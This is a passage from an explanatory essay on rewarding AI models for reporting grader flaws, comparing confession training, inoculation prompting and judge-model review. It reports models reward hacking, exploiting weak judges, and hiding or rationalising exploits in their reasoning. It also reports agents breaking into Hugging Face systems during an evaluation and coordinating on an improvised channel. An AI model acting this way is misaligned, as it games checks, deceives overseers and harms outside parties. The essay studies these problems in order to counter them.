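OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking with a reward for a different kind of report, in which the model says whether it followed its instructions. After the model answers, it receives a request for a confession, where it lists what the answer was supposed to do, says whether the answer did each of those things, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

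In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, though the counts weren't reliable, and admitted in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement.

Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without admitting it in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour it failed to admit depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth. OpenAI says that most of the missed confessions came from confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous.

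The most relevant experiment used a deliberately weak judge to score both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, which scored higher with the weak judge and lower with a stronger one. Over the same period its confessions became more honest, and by the end it admitted nearly all the cases where it had broken its instructions.

This is encouraging for a bounty, because the model could presumably have learned to fool the weak judge in its confessions too. OpenAI thinks that giving a truthful account with evidence is usually easier than inventing one that a judge will believe. That might also hold for true flaw reports. It helps less with false ones, because a model that can't solve a hard task may have nothing true to report that would earn a reward. OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept.

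Rewarding confessions didn't stop the model from exploiting the judge. The exploit still earned its full score and the confession earned a separate reward, so the model never had to choose between them, as it would under a flaw bounty. A confession also covers only what the model did. If the model notices that the test for 7 is wrong and submits the correct function anyway, it has nothing to confess, although a report of that flaw is the kind a developer should want most.

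The developer could combine the two methods by asking the model after each task to describe any exploits it knows about, and applying the reward for reporting only to that description. That reward then wouldn't reinforce the exploit, but the score the exploit earned on the task would still reinforce it. Lowering that score could teach the model not to report exploits, as with late reports. Leaving the task attempt out of training avoids both problems, although a model that expects this has less reason to finish the task well.

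### Telling the model that it may cheat

Dearnaley presents his plan as an alternative to inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that it may exploit the grader, or even asks it to. A model that cheats with permission isn't being dishonest, so training on those attempts should do less harm to its behaviour elsewhere. According to Dearnaley, research suggests that inoculation prompting reduces this harm by roughly 75–90%.

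Giving the model permission to use an exploit changes what the exploit means, but the exploit still gets the same reward. In the prime task, the model still learns to add the line for 7, and the developer doesn't find out that the test is wrong unless the model happens to mention it. A reporting reward is meant to change both outcomes. It is also more complicated, because someone has to check the reports, while inoculation prompting needs only a change to the prompt.

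Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that the wording of the instructions may do little to stop the exploit itself. They trained four small open models on 1,461 hard programming tasks. The grader had three weaknesses taken from earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues. One let a program end the test run early and make it look successful. The instructions described all three weaknesses under five framings, ranging from asking the model to use them to forbidding it from doing so.

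The models learned to exploit the grader under every framing. Their scores rose, but a stricter grader without the three weaknesses passed almost none of their programs. Forbidding the exploits delayed and reduced the cheating without preventing it, and the models' written reasoning then often hid the exploit or presented it as legitimate. One model could still identify the three methods as reward hacking, but it described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking. This would be a problem for a bounty, since a model that explains away its exploits may not think it has anything to report.

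The tasks were hard for such small models, which might have solved few of them even with a sound grader. These results also concern only cheating on the tasks, while inoculation prompting is mainly meant to limit the damage to a model's behavior elsewhere. That protection may depend on how the developer gives permission to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on synthetic documents, which are texts written to change what a model believes, did not protect against misalignment from reward hacking.

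Both methods could also make models better at finding exploits. Dearnaley acknowledges that his plan trains a model to look for ways to cheat. He suggests asking for this explicitly during training, so that the model is less likely to do it unprompted. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 new types. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. These models had learned to use exploits, so a model trained to report them might behave better. But the difference between GPT-OSS and Qwen suggests that developers can't assume the habit will stay confined to training.

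A flaw report can also teach an exploit to other models that read it. Hu and colleagues gave models ten programs, written by a model that had learned to cheat, that had passed the leaky grader on other tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in the same way in 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%. This is another reason not to let models in training read the queue of reports.

### What developers have described

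A developer can also have other models look for flaws. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training process in which one group of judge models examined tasks that no attempt had solved, to assess whether each task was just hard or had a faulty description, environment or grader. Other judges checked whether successful programs had exploited gaps in the tests, and whether hidden tests required something the task never mentioned. Attempts that the judges classified as successful hacks scored 0.

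This avoids rewarding the model for complaints about its grader, but the judges have to notice the problem without reports from the model. If some attempts at the prime task add the line for 7, the task no longer looks unsolvable, and a judge has to recognise those successes as exploits. Reports can add information even when someone is already monitoring the model. In Gomez's 720 runs with the reporting tool, monitoring of the models' reasoning and code comments identified the flaw in 275, and the reports identified it in another 73.

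OpenAI has proposed rewarding agents during training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely, which is close to rewarding flaw reports. The proposal followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Gomez, some tasks were impossible as OpenAI had set them up, and the agents looked for ways around them instead of reporting them. Tasks that no model had previously solved made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the agents' discussion on a channel they had improvised. OpenAI's review listed difficult tasks without a safe exit among the problems that contributed to the incident. Unlike Dearnaley's plan, OpenAI's proposal would cover a task with a missing file, because the model wouldn't have to demonstrate an exploit.

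The incident also shows why a developer might want to read some mistaken reports. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had found an answer, so they continued the break-in for days after they had the right one. If they had told OpenAI what they believed, they would have lost points under the penalty for rejected reports, but a person who read the report could have corrected them and perhaps ended the attack.
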